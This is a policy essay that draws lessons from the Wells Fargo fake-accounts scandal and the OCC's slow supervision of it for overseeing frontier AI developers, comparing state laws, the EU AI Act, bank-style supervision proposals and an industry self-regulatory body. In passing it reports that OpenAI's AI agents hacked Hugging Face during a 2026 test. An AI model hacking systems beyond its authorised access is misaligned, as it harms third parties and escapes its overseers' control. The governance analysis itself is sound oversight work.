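# Lessons from the Wells Fargo supervisory failure for overseeing AI developers

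## The Wells Fargo case and who oversees AI developers today

For years, branch employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, opened accounts in customers' names without asking them, mostly to meet sales targets. In September 2016, two federal agencies and the city of Los Angeles penalised the bank for it. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had been inspecting Wells Fargo all along. Its inspectors could read the bank's internal records and had known of complaints about sales practices since around the start of 2010, but they did not examine how the bank controlled those practices until 2015.

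The Wells Fargo case is relevant to artificial intelligence because governments are now deciding how to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One option is bank-style supervision, in which officials can demand non-public information and have discretion to act on it. Wells Fargo was supervised this way, and the supervision failed for years. It could fail at an AI developer too if trouble there also takes the form of many small failures in different places. Nobody appears to have published a direct application of the Wells Fargo record to AI developers, so any lesson drawn for them is an inference.

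### The sales target and the accounts

Wells Fargo built its retail business on cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. Most banks do this, and it is legal. Wells Fargo's goal was eight products per household, and its slogan was "Going for Gr-Eight". The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) traces the slogan to a 2006 strategic initiative that promoted doubling the number of products per customer. By the second quarter of 2010, the bank had reached a record 6.06 products per household, according to *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020), an audit by the Treasury Department's inspector general.

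Branch employees earned extra pay for meeting their targets, and thousands of them met the targets by inventing sales. The CFPB, the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law, describes their methods in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*. An employee opened a deposit account without the customer's knowledge, then moved money into it from the customer's real account so that the new one looked active and counted as a sale. Sometimes the real account then ran short and the bank charged the customer an overdraft fee. Other employees applied for credit cards in customers' names, or issued debit cards and set the PINs themselves. Some made up email addresses to enrol people in online banking.

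The bank's first analysis, which the CFPB cited in 2016, identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card accounts as possibly unauthorised. A year later, Wells Fargo (2017) announced the results of a wider review, in which an outside firm examined more than 165 million accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016 and flagged about 3.5 million, or roughly one in fifty. Both totals are estimates. The firm relied on patterns of account use that also appear in some accounts customers wanted, so the 3.5 million probably includes genuine ones.

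The harm in each case was small. About 190,000 of the 3.5 million accounts had incurred fees, and the bank refunded about $6.1 million, or around $32 for each of those accounts. The refunds leave out damage to customers' credit scores, part of which a separate $142 million class-action settlement was meant to cover. Even so, an inspector who came across any one of these accounts would have seen a minor grievance.

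On 8 September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $100 million to the CFPB, then the agency's largest fine, $35 million to the OCC, and $50 million to the City and County of Los Angeles. The city had sued in May 2015, after the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the bank's sales culture. The federal orders also required the bank to repay customers and hire an independent consultant to review its sales practices. More penalties followed, including a 2018 limit on the company's total assets. In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, attributes the case to years of pressure on employees to meet unrealistic sales goals. In the settlement, the bank admitted that some leaders of its branch division had played down the problem to OCC examiners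 in 2015.

### The OCC, its examiners and what they can do

The OCC is part of the Treasury Department. In *Testimony of Thomas J. Curry*, Curry (2016), who then ran the agency as Comptroller of the Currency, described its job to the Senate banking committee twelve days after the penalties. The OCC charters national banks, writes rules for them and supervises them, and aims to ensure that they operate safely, treat customers fairly and obey the law. The CFPB also oversees how large banks sell to consumers, and the Federal Reserve supervises the holding company that owns Wells Fargo Bank.

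The OCC's bank inspectors are called examiners. At the largest banks the agency keeps what the OCC's *Bank Supervision and Examination* calls a "continuous, on-site presence", so an examiner may work for years from an office on the bank's premises. Examiners spend much of their time reading board papers, internal audit findings and management reports, and questioning executives about them. They also carry out targeted examinations of a single subject, such as fraud controls or pay, and usually report the results to the bank in a supervisory letter. Once a year they issue a full report of examination.

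An examiner can go deeper through transaction testing, which means checking actual cases or records instead of relying on a description of the process that handles them. For a complaints system, the examiner would take a sample of complaints and trace what the bank did with each one. Under the OCC's handbooks, examiners largely use their own judgement about how much testing to do, but they are expected to do some even in areas that look low-risk.

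Resident examiners drew criticism well before the scandal became national news. In December 2013, a team of international regulators that Curry had asked to review the OCC recommended moving examiners out of the biggest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. The OCC took up the idea. Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision* describes a plan to cut the number of on-site examiners and move top experts to industry-wide reviews. The large-bank programme then had about 620 examiners.

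When examiners find a weakness, they usually send the bank a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written demand to correct it, before anyone punishes the bank. The OCC's current manual, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), prescribes five parts: the concern, its root cause, the likely consequence of doing nothing, the correction the examiners expect, and management's commitment to make it, with dates and the people responsible. An MRA is confidential, so customers and investors do not see it. It carries no fine, and its force comes from what the OCC may do next if the bank delays.

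An enforcement order is public and legally binding. The main type is the cease-and-desist order, called a consent order when the bank's board agrees to it. According to the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), the agency can enforce such an order in federal court and fine a bank that violates it. A wilful violation is grounds for receivership, in which the government takes over the bank. Informal agreements, which the OCC typically doesn't publish, fall between MRAs and public orders. The agency generally escalates one step at a time and gives the bank a chance to fix the problem at each step.

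The OCC moved through these steps slowly with Wells Fargo. By Curry's account, it issued one MRA on the branch division's oversight of sales practices in April 2015 and five broader ones in June. Consultants whom the bank hired on the OCC's instructions reported between October 2015 and May 2016. In July 2016 the OCC told the bank's chairman that the bank had engaged in "unsafe or unsound" practices, a legal finding that allows the OCC to issue an order, and it issued the order in September. For the seventeen months between the first MRA and the order, customers had no way of knowing that the OCC had formally found fault with how Wells Fargo oversaw its sales.

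Regulators have since narrowed the use of MRAs. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) announced a joint rule with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that limits MRAs to two situations. In the first, imprudent conduct has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the national deposit insurance fund. In the second, the bank has broken a banking law. For lesser weaknesses, examiners may offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore and whose outcome examiners may not track. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026. The Federal Register (2026) records objections that it disregards risks to consumers and will stop examiners from catching problems early. The agencies replied that their resources are best used on material financial risks.

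Under the new standard, unauthorised accounts on that scale would surely count as a violation of law, once somebody had established that they existed. But the OCC issued its April 2015 MRA over a missing governance framework, before it had measured the problem. The financial test would not have helped much either, since a few million dollars in refunds is very little for a company with $1.9 trillion in assets. Today's examiners would probably have to raise the same concern as an observation rather than an MRA. Anyone who proposes bank supervision as a model for AI should therefore say which version they mean.

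### Two reviews of the supervisors

Two official reviews examined why the OCC had taken so long. Curry ordered the first and announced it in his Senate testimony. Enterprise Governance Supervision, a division outside the office that supervises large banks, carried it out. Its reviewers went through the examiners' plans, working papers, letters and conclusions on Wells Fargo. They also looked at the unit that receives complaints and whistleblower cases for the OCC, and judged its handling of them satisfactory. Most of the material they discuss dates from 2010 to 2016.

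The reviewers finished their work in April 2017. Their main conclusion was that the OCC had not acted in a timely and effective way after the bank and the OCC's own examiners identified significant problems with complaints and sales practices. Examiners had paid too much attention to whether the bank had processes in place and too little to the results of those processes. The reviewers made nine recommendations. They also acknowledged that the agency had given examiners little guidance on reviewing sales incentives, which shifts some of the blame from on-site examiners to headquarters.

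The second review came from outside the OCC, from the Treasury Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits the department's bureaus. Its staff interviewed OCC officials and current and former members of the Wells Fargo examination team, and read examination reports, working papers, MRAs, audit reports and whistleblower complaints. The audit covers January 2009 to May 2017. The original plan was to cover 2011 to 2017, but the auditors moved the start back after learning of earlier complaints. They did most of the work between October 2016 and September 2017, kept checking for changes until March 2020, and published in September 2020, four years after the penalties.

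Treasury OIG concluded that examiners had missed opportunities from 2010 to 2014 to analyse and address problems in the bank's incentive pay. It also found that the OCC had no formal process for tracking a whistleblower's report from arrival to resolution. The OCC agreed with both findings. The auditors made no recommendations because the OCC told them it had already carried out all nine recommendations from 2017. They checked the paperwork for two of the nine.

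The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both teams drew on the same OCC files and the auditors had read the earlier report. Both teams also knew the outcome, which makes old warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The auditors' central claim, that the OCC could have grasped the size of the problem sooner, is a counterfactual judgement, and they present it as their opinion.

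The auditors thought the OCC's actions from 2015 onwards were appropriate, but the OCC's own reviewers called the scope of the February 2015 examination deficient because examiners had again assessed complaint handling without testing any complaints. If the internal reviewers are right, the weakness persisted after the OCC began to take sales practices seriously. Their review deserves some extra weight, since an agency has little reason to invent faults in its own work.

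### What an overseer may demand of an AI developer

No official body has the standing access to a frontier AI developer that the OCC has to a national bank. There are newer laws, but most of them rely on developers to describe their own safety work.

The best-known state law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which was enacted in September 2025. Its main provisions require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protect whistleblowers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.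 A company that breaks its own published framework violates the law, but only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 as enacted gives nobody the right to inspect on site the records behind the summaries.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover a 2026 hack by OpenAI's systems. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both the bill and the law, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

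California has begun to expand oversight of AI developers. SB 813 creates a class of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029, but as Moses notes, neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on "embedded auditors", who sound much like resident examiners. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, sets out next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Turning these plans into duties would in most cases take new legislation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to have effects across the United States and abroad.

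New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three, which all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the terms she announced, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank supervisor, to assess large developers and publish annual reports. This gives New York the closest institutional tie to banking of the American arrangements, although the office starts with far weaker powers over AI developers than the department has over banks.

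The European Union's AI Act goes further. It puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier ones where a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, with enforcement powers that the act set to begin on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Article 93 lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a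 company can be fined for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

No US federal statute appears to give any agency an examiner's powers over frontier developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make developers report on large training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry and order companies to file reports about their conduct. Congress can still hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that the new Democratic majorities will look closely at how developers test and monitor their models.

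The government also has a technical body for evaluating models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask whether staffing changes have weakened the center's capacity and independence. The Justice Department has a task force that, according to Moses, targets AI laws including California's, so some of the state powers described above may not survive.

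The OCC had better access to Wells Fargo than these arrangements give AI overseers. Its examiners could open a file without special grounds, and they did not have to wait for a company to publish a framework or report an incident. More access would still help an AI overseer, who may currently never see the relevant records. But the OCC's examiners had the records and saw the problem as a series of complaints and dismissals that each seemed to have an ordinary explanation.

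Another reason the AI laws could have trouble with many small failures is how they define risk. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk by what a single incident might cause: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. That definition is sensible for disasters, but it is a poor way to notice a company whose safety work is failing a little in many places at once, with no single event that looks serious.

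## The case for supervising AI developers as banks are supervised

The main argument for giving officials an examiner's powers over AI developers is that nobody yet knows what detailed rules should require. Wills makes this argument in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the AI governance research organisation GovAI that summarises his longer 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. In the paper, he argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervisors could achieve that goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The technology changes fast enough to make rigid rules obsolete, and many of the worst risks are still speculative, so he would have officials watch closely now and intervene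 if the risks become real.

### Access, discretion and a team for each company

Wills's scheme starts with a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company submits to supervision. Without first opening a formal investigation, supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at every level and ask for more information when something worried them.

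Supervisors would also decide how to respond to their findings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they identified serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes to the system or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. Wills wants these powers to cover unannounced models that a developer uses internally. A regulator who waits for product launches would miss these models, so supervision would target the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or uses.

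US officials already intervene against particular models, but they improvise. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. Lawfare's article favours an industry body under government supervision, but the episode also supports Wills's case for bank-style supervision. Officials will probably use discretion over frontier models whatever the law is, and they would use it better if they knew the companies.

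Bennett, in an online essay, adds two features to Wills's scheme and calls the result "dedicated continuous supervision". Continuous means that supervisors receive information all the time. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors also meet managers regularly and sometimes examine one subject in depth. Dedicated means that particular staff work on one company for long enough to understand it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Bennett does not think supervisors need an office on the company's premises, and British bank regulators tend to manage without one.

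Bank supervision goes further than what AI developers have so far offered voluntarily. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access its employees have, and cites bank supervision as a model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) replies that bank supervisors have three things the plan leaves out: pay that the bank does not control, known steps for escalating from a question to an order, and, as the last step, the power to stop the bank from doing something.

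### What the supervisors would examine

Financial supervisors usually start by examining a company's process for managing risk, and leave the company to do the managing. Supervisors of an AI developer might similarly ask who decides that a model is safe to use, what evidence that person needs and what happens when a colleague objects. They would investigate further when an answer mattered a great deal or looked wrong, for example by trying to reproduce a surprising safety test result.

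Bennett's rule of thumb is that supervisors should be able to see whatever the company's safety team relies on, or ought to rely on. That includes logs of model outputs, with customers' identities removed, and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also includes versions of a model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because these show what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Supervisors might occasionally need the training data, for example to check for tampering, but probably not the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. They would inspect a model's internal workings at the company's offices, so that the government would not hold a second copy that spies could steal.

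*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a federal law to supervise AI developers much as banks are supervised. It would cover companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's would examine how each company behaves, while separate teams would test the models. ARI wants both because they catch different failures. For example, testers may find that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company has done nothing about it, while examiners may find that the company never ran the tests.

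ARI has also published a fictional account of a year at a supervised developer. A standing team of ten to twelve examiners works at the company. After two years they know which of its evaluations are rigorous, and when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, the lead examiner knows to ask why. Later, government testers get further with a new model on hacking tasks than the company's own testers did. The lead examiner sends a letter giving the company seven days to respond. In the meantime, the company stops using the model internally because its own published safety framework requires that. They settle the matter within weeks, and the public never hears of it.

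Supporters of the plan wrote this story, so it can only show what they have in mind. Its examiners notice the right thing and act on it promptly, which the OCC's examiners failed to do. The confidential letter works much like an MRA and has the same drawback, because outsiders would not have known if the company had stalled.

An AI supervisor should also be wary of copying bank supervisors' habit of starting with processes, since the OCC's examiners at Wells Fargo seldom got beyond them. ARI's testing teams would check results directly, but only the results of model tests. The government would have to rely on examiners to learn whether managers were overruling safety staff or quietly dropping safety work, and the examiners would need to pull actual cases and see what happened in each.

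### What AI shares with finance and nuclear power

Wills points out that governments supervise many technical industries, including aviation and pharmaceuticals. Bennett finds full supervision, with continuous monitoring and dedicated staff, only in finance and nuclear power, and argues that AI resembles these two industries in five ways.

The first condition is that companies can game fixed rules. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, gives an example in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* Early international rules on how much capital banks must hold against possible losses treated a promise to lend for up to one year as riskless, and a longer promise as carrying some risk. Banks responded by offering many credit lines that lasted just under a year. They complied with the rule while taking more risk than regulators had expected, and somebody had to look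 inside the banks to notice. An AI developer could presumably game a computing threshold or a fixed set of tests in a similar way. Bennett is less sure of this condition than of the others. AI developers have plenty of money at stake, but he does not know why gaming is worse in some industries, or whether AI is one of them.

Large banks are also very hard to understand from outside. AI developers are at least as hard, because even their own researchers understand the technology poorly. Bennett concedes that finance and nuclear power have agreed measures of risk and that AI does not, which he takes as a further reason to rely on judgement over rules. That seems right, although the lack of agreed measures also makes it easier for a company to dispute an examiner's judgement.

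Supervisors also need regular contact with companies because problems can develop quickly. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a lender to technology start-ups, lost more than $40 billion in deposits on 9 March 2023 and expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. A yearly inspection is not much use against a run that fast. AI developers concentrate their safety testing around the release of new models, but some of the most serious risks may come earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model in its own research. Supervisors in regular contact with the company would have some chance of hearing about such use.

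The last two conditions for supervision this intensive are that accidents would do great damage and that there are few companies to watch. Bennett assumes, without arguing for it, that AI accidents could be about as bad as those in finance or nuclear power. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and, by Bennett's count, three to six companies at the AI frontier. Six teams of 20 would come to 120 people, about a fifth of the OCC's large-bank staff when it was planning to move examiners out of the banks. Finding 120 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them, since AI developers offer far higher salaries than the government does.

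This whole case rests on analogy, and Bennett admits its weakness. Finance and nuclear power may have come under intensive supervision for political reasons, such as public fear of nuclear accidents, rather than because such supervision works.

### The objection from banking

Wells Fargo's examiners had most of what Wills and Bennett ask for. They had access, discretion and continuous contact with the bank, and many of them worked on nothing else. They still took years to act. Similar things have happened elsewhere, so we may be able to learn something about supervision in general from this case.

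SVB is the best documented case, because the Federal Reserve published many of its own supervisory papers afterwards. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, against about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. When its internal models gave worrying results, SVB changed the models' assumptions and carried on. Supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly even to that. According to Tarullo, they had concentrated almost entirely on how SVB managed the risk of running short of cash, and hardly at all on how large that risk was. The OCC had made the same mistake with a different risk at Wells Fargo.

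The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2019), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that supervisors had found underlying risks at large banks before the 2007–2009 financial crisis but did not always act on them. Switzerland's supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

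Tarullo's explanation is mostly about examiners' careers. The heads of an agency can't watch what their examiners do each day, so they issue priorities, which accumulate into a checklist. Examiners protect themselves by working through it. If they spend weeks on a problem that isn't on the list, they may neglect something that is, and their superiors may then refuse to back the finding. A bank that learns of the refusal has less reason to listen to that examiner in future. When Tarullo has asked supervisors whether they worry more about being blamed for a bank failure, they have generally told him that a failure is unlikely and far off, whereas the consequences of ignoring the leadership's priorities are immediate. So even leaders who want tough supervision can end up with staff who miss problems the leaders did not think of.

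Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to 2025, describes a similar problem in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). He writes that supervisors turn to checklists for fear of making mistakes, and that each year's plan mostly carries over the previous year's priorities. An examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. If Tarullo and Hsu are right, the problem could be worse in AI than in banking, because a new supervisor would have little experience to write a good checklist from.

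Outside pressure also pushes examiners toward leniency. A bank can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress when an examiner demands too much, but outsiders cannot see when an examiner demands too little. In 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties protested that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many of them after heavy losses on commercial property. An AI supervisor who delayed a popular model would probably face similar pressure.

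Tarullo says supervision brings real benefits when an agency's leaders support it. But he claims that serious failures will keep happening even under leaders who want supervision to be strict.

### Capture and its remedies

A more familiar explanation is capture, in which supervisors come to serve the companies they oversee. Some may go easy on a bank because they hope to work there, and others may spend so long among bankers that they start to think like them. Wills thinks the risk is especially high where companies pay much better than the government. Bennett considers capture the one problem that supervision makes worse than other kinds of regulation do, because supervisors have wide discretion and work largely in secret.

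Tarullo accepts that this happens to some individuals but doubts that it explains much, because banks have good reason to hire rigorous people. He cites a 2014 study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, which found that supervisors move to banks mainly when tougher enforcement makes their expertise more valuable, not as a reward for leniency. The subtler kind of capture is harder to dismiss. Hsu recalls that before 2008, when each bank's supervisory team had considerable autonomy, many teams believed their bank was above average.

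The OCC had treated capture as a risk, and GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) assessed its defences. The agency moved the lead examiner at each large bank to a different bank every five years. Staff from outside the examination reviewed its findings before the bank received them, and examiners disclosed their finances and stepped aside if they had a conflict of interest. But GAO (2019) also found that examiners did not have to record important conversations with bankers, even though these could decide whether the OCC acted. It found too that the OCC had no policy of checking its data on conflicts of interest when it chose an examination team. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* reported that teams also had to delete drafts of key documents. Without notes or drafts, a later reviewer would struggle to tell whether an examiner had missed a problem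 or had been talked out of raising it. RegReport's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019) reported that GAO made its nine recommendations despite the OCC's objections.

Supporters of supervision reply that the OCC had the right powers and used them badly. A regulator with less access would have done no better, and an AI developer can hide more from officials who only read its published reports. On this view the answer is to keep the powers and manage the supervisors better. Bennett borrows a list of ways to do so from Wills's paper:

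- move supervisors to a different company at least every five years
- do some of the traditional on-site work elsewhere
- make supervisors wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised
- examine the same issue at several companies at once, known as a horizontal examination
- give several agencies overlapping responsibility
- have other organisations review the supervisors' work
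- hire people with different outlooks, and appoint a devil's advocate

Some of these look more promising than others in light of Wells Fargo. Three federal agencies had overlapping responsibilities there, and each could have assumed that another was dealing with the problem. Rotation every five years would have brought in a new lead examiner about once between the first complaints and the OCC's first MRA on sales practices, but it also loses some of the detailed knowledge that a dedicated team exists to build up. The OCC planned to move examiners off site, but American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reported that Comptroller Joseph Otting had cancelled the plan as impractical.

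Horizontal examinations, which compare several firms, seem the most useful. An examiner who sees only one bank has little to compare the complaints about it with, and a team that has grown fond of its bank will tend to believe its explanations. Examiners who put the same questions to five AI developers could more easily spot one whose safety tests had become suspiciously short.

But most of the list is aimed at capture and does little about the career worries Tarullo describes. An examiner who has just arrived from another company still has the same checklist and the same boss. Tarullo thinks a fixed procedure for escalating concerns, with named officials and deadlines, would help a little. He is more interested in how the Federal Reserve has supervised the eight largest banking groups since the financial crisis. Supervisors from all eight teams sit on committees with economists and market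 specialists, where they can raise a half-formed worry without risking their reputations. Staff have told him that the programme became rigid over time, and he thinks extending it to thousands of banks would take far too many skilled people. The staffing problem hardly applies to AI, where there may be only half a dozen companies to supervise.

Tarullo's best hope for bank supervision is AI, though he admits that the idea is speculative. A government model would read everything the agencies hold on each bank and flag anomalies, and supervisors would have to record what they did about each one. This could reduce the career risk of raising awkward concerns, because supervisors would no longer have to volunteer them.

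### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Stories about failed banks leave out the banks that supervisors kept out of trouble, so researchers need to compare many banks to measure the effect of supervision. They can't just compare closely supervised banks with lightly supervised ones, because supervisors spend more time on banks that already look risky. Close supervision would then appear to cause the problems that prompted it.

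Researchers can get around this problem by studying changes in supervision that are unrelated to a bank's condition. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2024) studied how banks behaved after regulators closed offices. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used a natural experiment, an outside event that changed supervision for some banks and not others. Tarullo reads their results as showing that on-site examination makes supervision more effective. He also lists *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser. Most researchers in this field work with a banking agency, which gives them access to confidential data such as bank ratings but also means that agencies are partly studying themselves.

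Tarullo concludes that, together, these studies suggest supervision has made the banking system safer, though their findings vary, partly because they examine different questions. He does not find this very reassuring. Supervision can help on average and still miss the occasional disaster, as it did when SVB and two other sizeable banks failed in the spring of 2023. Another of the studies, by Beyhaghi and colleagues (2026), found that examiners become more lenient when the economy is growing, which is when banks tend to build up the risks that later make them fail.

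The evidence is even weaker for AI, because the studies are about whether banks take financial risks. Wells Fargo was never close to failing, and a supervisor could keep a bank solvent but miss millions of unauthorised accounts. The studies give some reason to think that officials with access to a company can change how it behaves, but they don't show that those officials would notice a decline in its safety work.

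### How US regulators narrowed bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

The US government has been cutting back bank supervision while AI policy advocates have been proposing it as a model. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, for example, proposed the new limits on MRAs. The Federal Reserve did not join them but has moved in the same direction. In June 2025 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors should pay less attention to "processes" and "documentation" and more to material financial risk. That October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%.

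The Federal Reserve has also made two changes that affect the remedies for capture and missed warnings. In November 2025 it revised its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient, provided its capital and cash positions are satisfactory. In April 2026 it began to require specific approval for every horizontal examination. Of the remedies Wills lists, these examinations would probably do the most to expose an unusual company.

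The regulators have a reasonable complaint. Banks have long said that examiners issue MRAs over trivial matters and insist on a single "best practice" when another method works as well. Tarullo agrees that this happens, and part of his own account of SVB describes supervisors who were too absorbed in process. But he calls the focus on financial risk alone "badly misguided", because a flawed process may do no visible damage until the economy turns. The OCC's reviewers also concluded from Wells Fargo that supervisors should do more than the regulators propose. They want supervisors to test whether a process works, which is more intrusive than checking that it exists, and much more intrusive than leaving it alone.

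The agencies made most of these changes without new legislation, so a future administration could reverse them or make similar changes to an AI supervisor. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to most other regulators, though perhaps not the Federal Reserve. A new AI agency would therefore probably answer to the White House, even if Congress tried to make it independent. ARI's plan offers some protection because it would write the main categories of risk into law and require the government to examine each one in every cycle. An unsympathetic president would find it harder to cancel the examinations, but could still have the examiners be lenient.

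## The case for an industry body, invited investigators or the courts

A president might find an industry body harder to control than a government agency. After *Trump v. Slaughter* he can probably dismiss the head of almost any agency that oversees AI developers, but he can't dismiss a private organisation's board. That is part of the appeal of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

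Two other alternatives to bank-style supervision need no new regulator. A company can invite outside investigators, or a state can take it to court. Both happened at OpenAI in 2026, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The idea of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI reached the White House within about three months. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that he proposed one in April and that Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper. In mid-July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version, in which independent technical experts would sit on the board and the industry would pay for the staff and computing power. The body would develop its tests for hacking and biological threats with government agencies and national laboratories.

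The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes Google's proposal that companies submit new models for testing up to thirty days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved effective, it would become mandatory for any frontier model deployed in the United States.

Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported, in a story that Claims Journal reprinted, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing, proposed an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. It was meant to please Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies tired of improvised restrictions on their models. Both would get a larger part in setting safety standards. Bloomberg could not establish who would pay for the regulator,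 how it would assess models, or what the SEC would do about companies that were still privately held.

Supporters of an industry body mostly argue that it would be faster and more expert than a government supervisor. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the idea by arguing that frontier AI moves much faster than federal rulemaking. Thomas adds that good AI engineers cost around $1 million a year, which an industry body could pay but Congress would never let a civil servant earn. Being able to pay such salaries would do much to solve the staffing problem that a government supervisor faces.

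Thomas's plan is far more detailed than the others. Any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join, although foreign developers would follow the rules without a vote. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. (FINRA's board has 12 independent members and 10 from industry.) The developers would elect their members jointly, so no company would own a seat, and a new independent member would need majority support from both groups. The supervising agency could veto a candidate, but only the board could remove a sitting member.

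The SRO's enforcement staff would examine developers much as the OCC examines banks. They would audit how a company selects its data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before anyone used them, even inside the company. If a company disputed a finding, the staff would first seek a settlement that fixed the problem. After a formal ruling, the company could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

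Each developer would also name safety officers. Officers from all the companies would form a committee that could take concerns directly to the SRO's board, and they might need an SRO licence to sign off on safety tests. Given what happened at Wells Fargo, this seems to be one of the better ideas in the plan. An officer who noticed something wrong could tell colleagues outside the company, and could lose her licence if she kept quiet.

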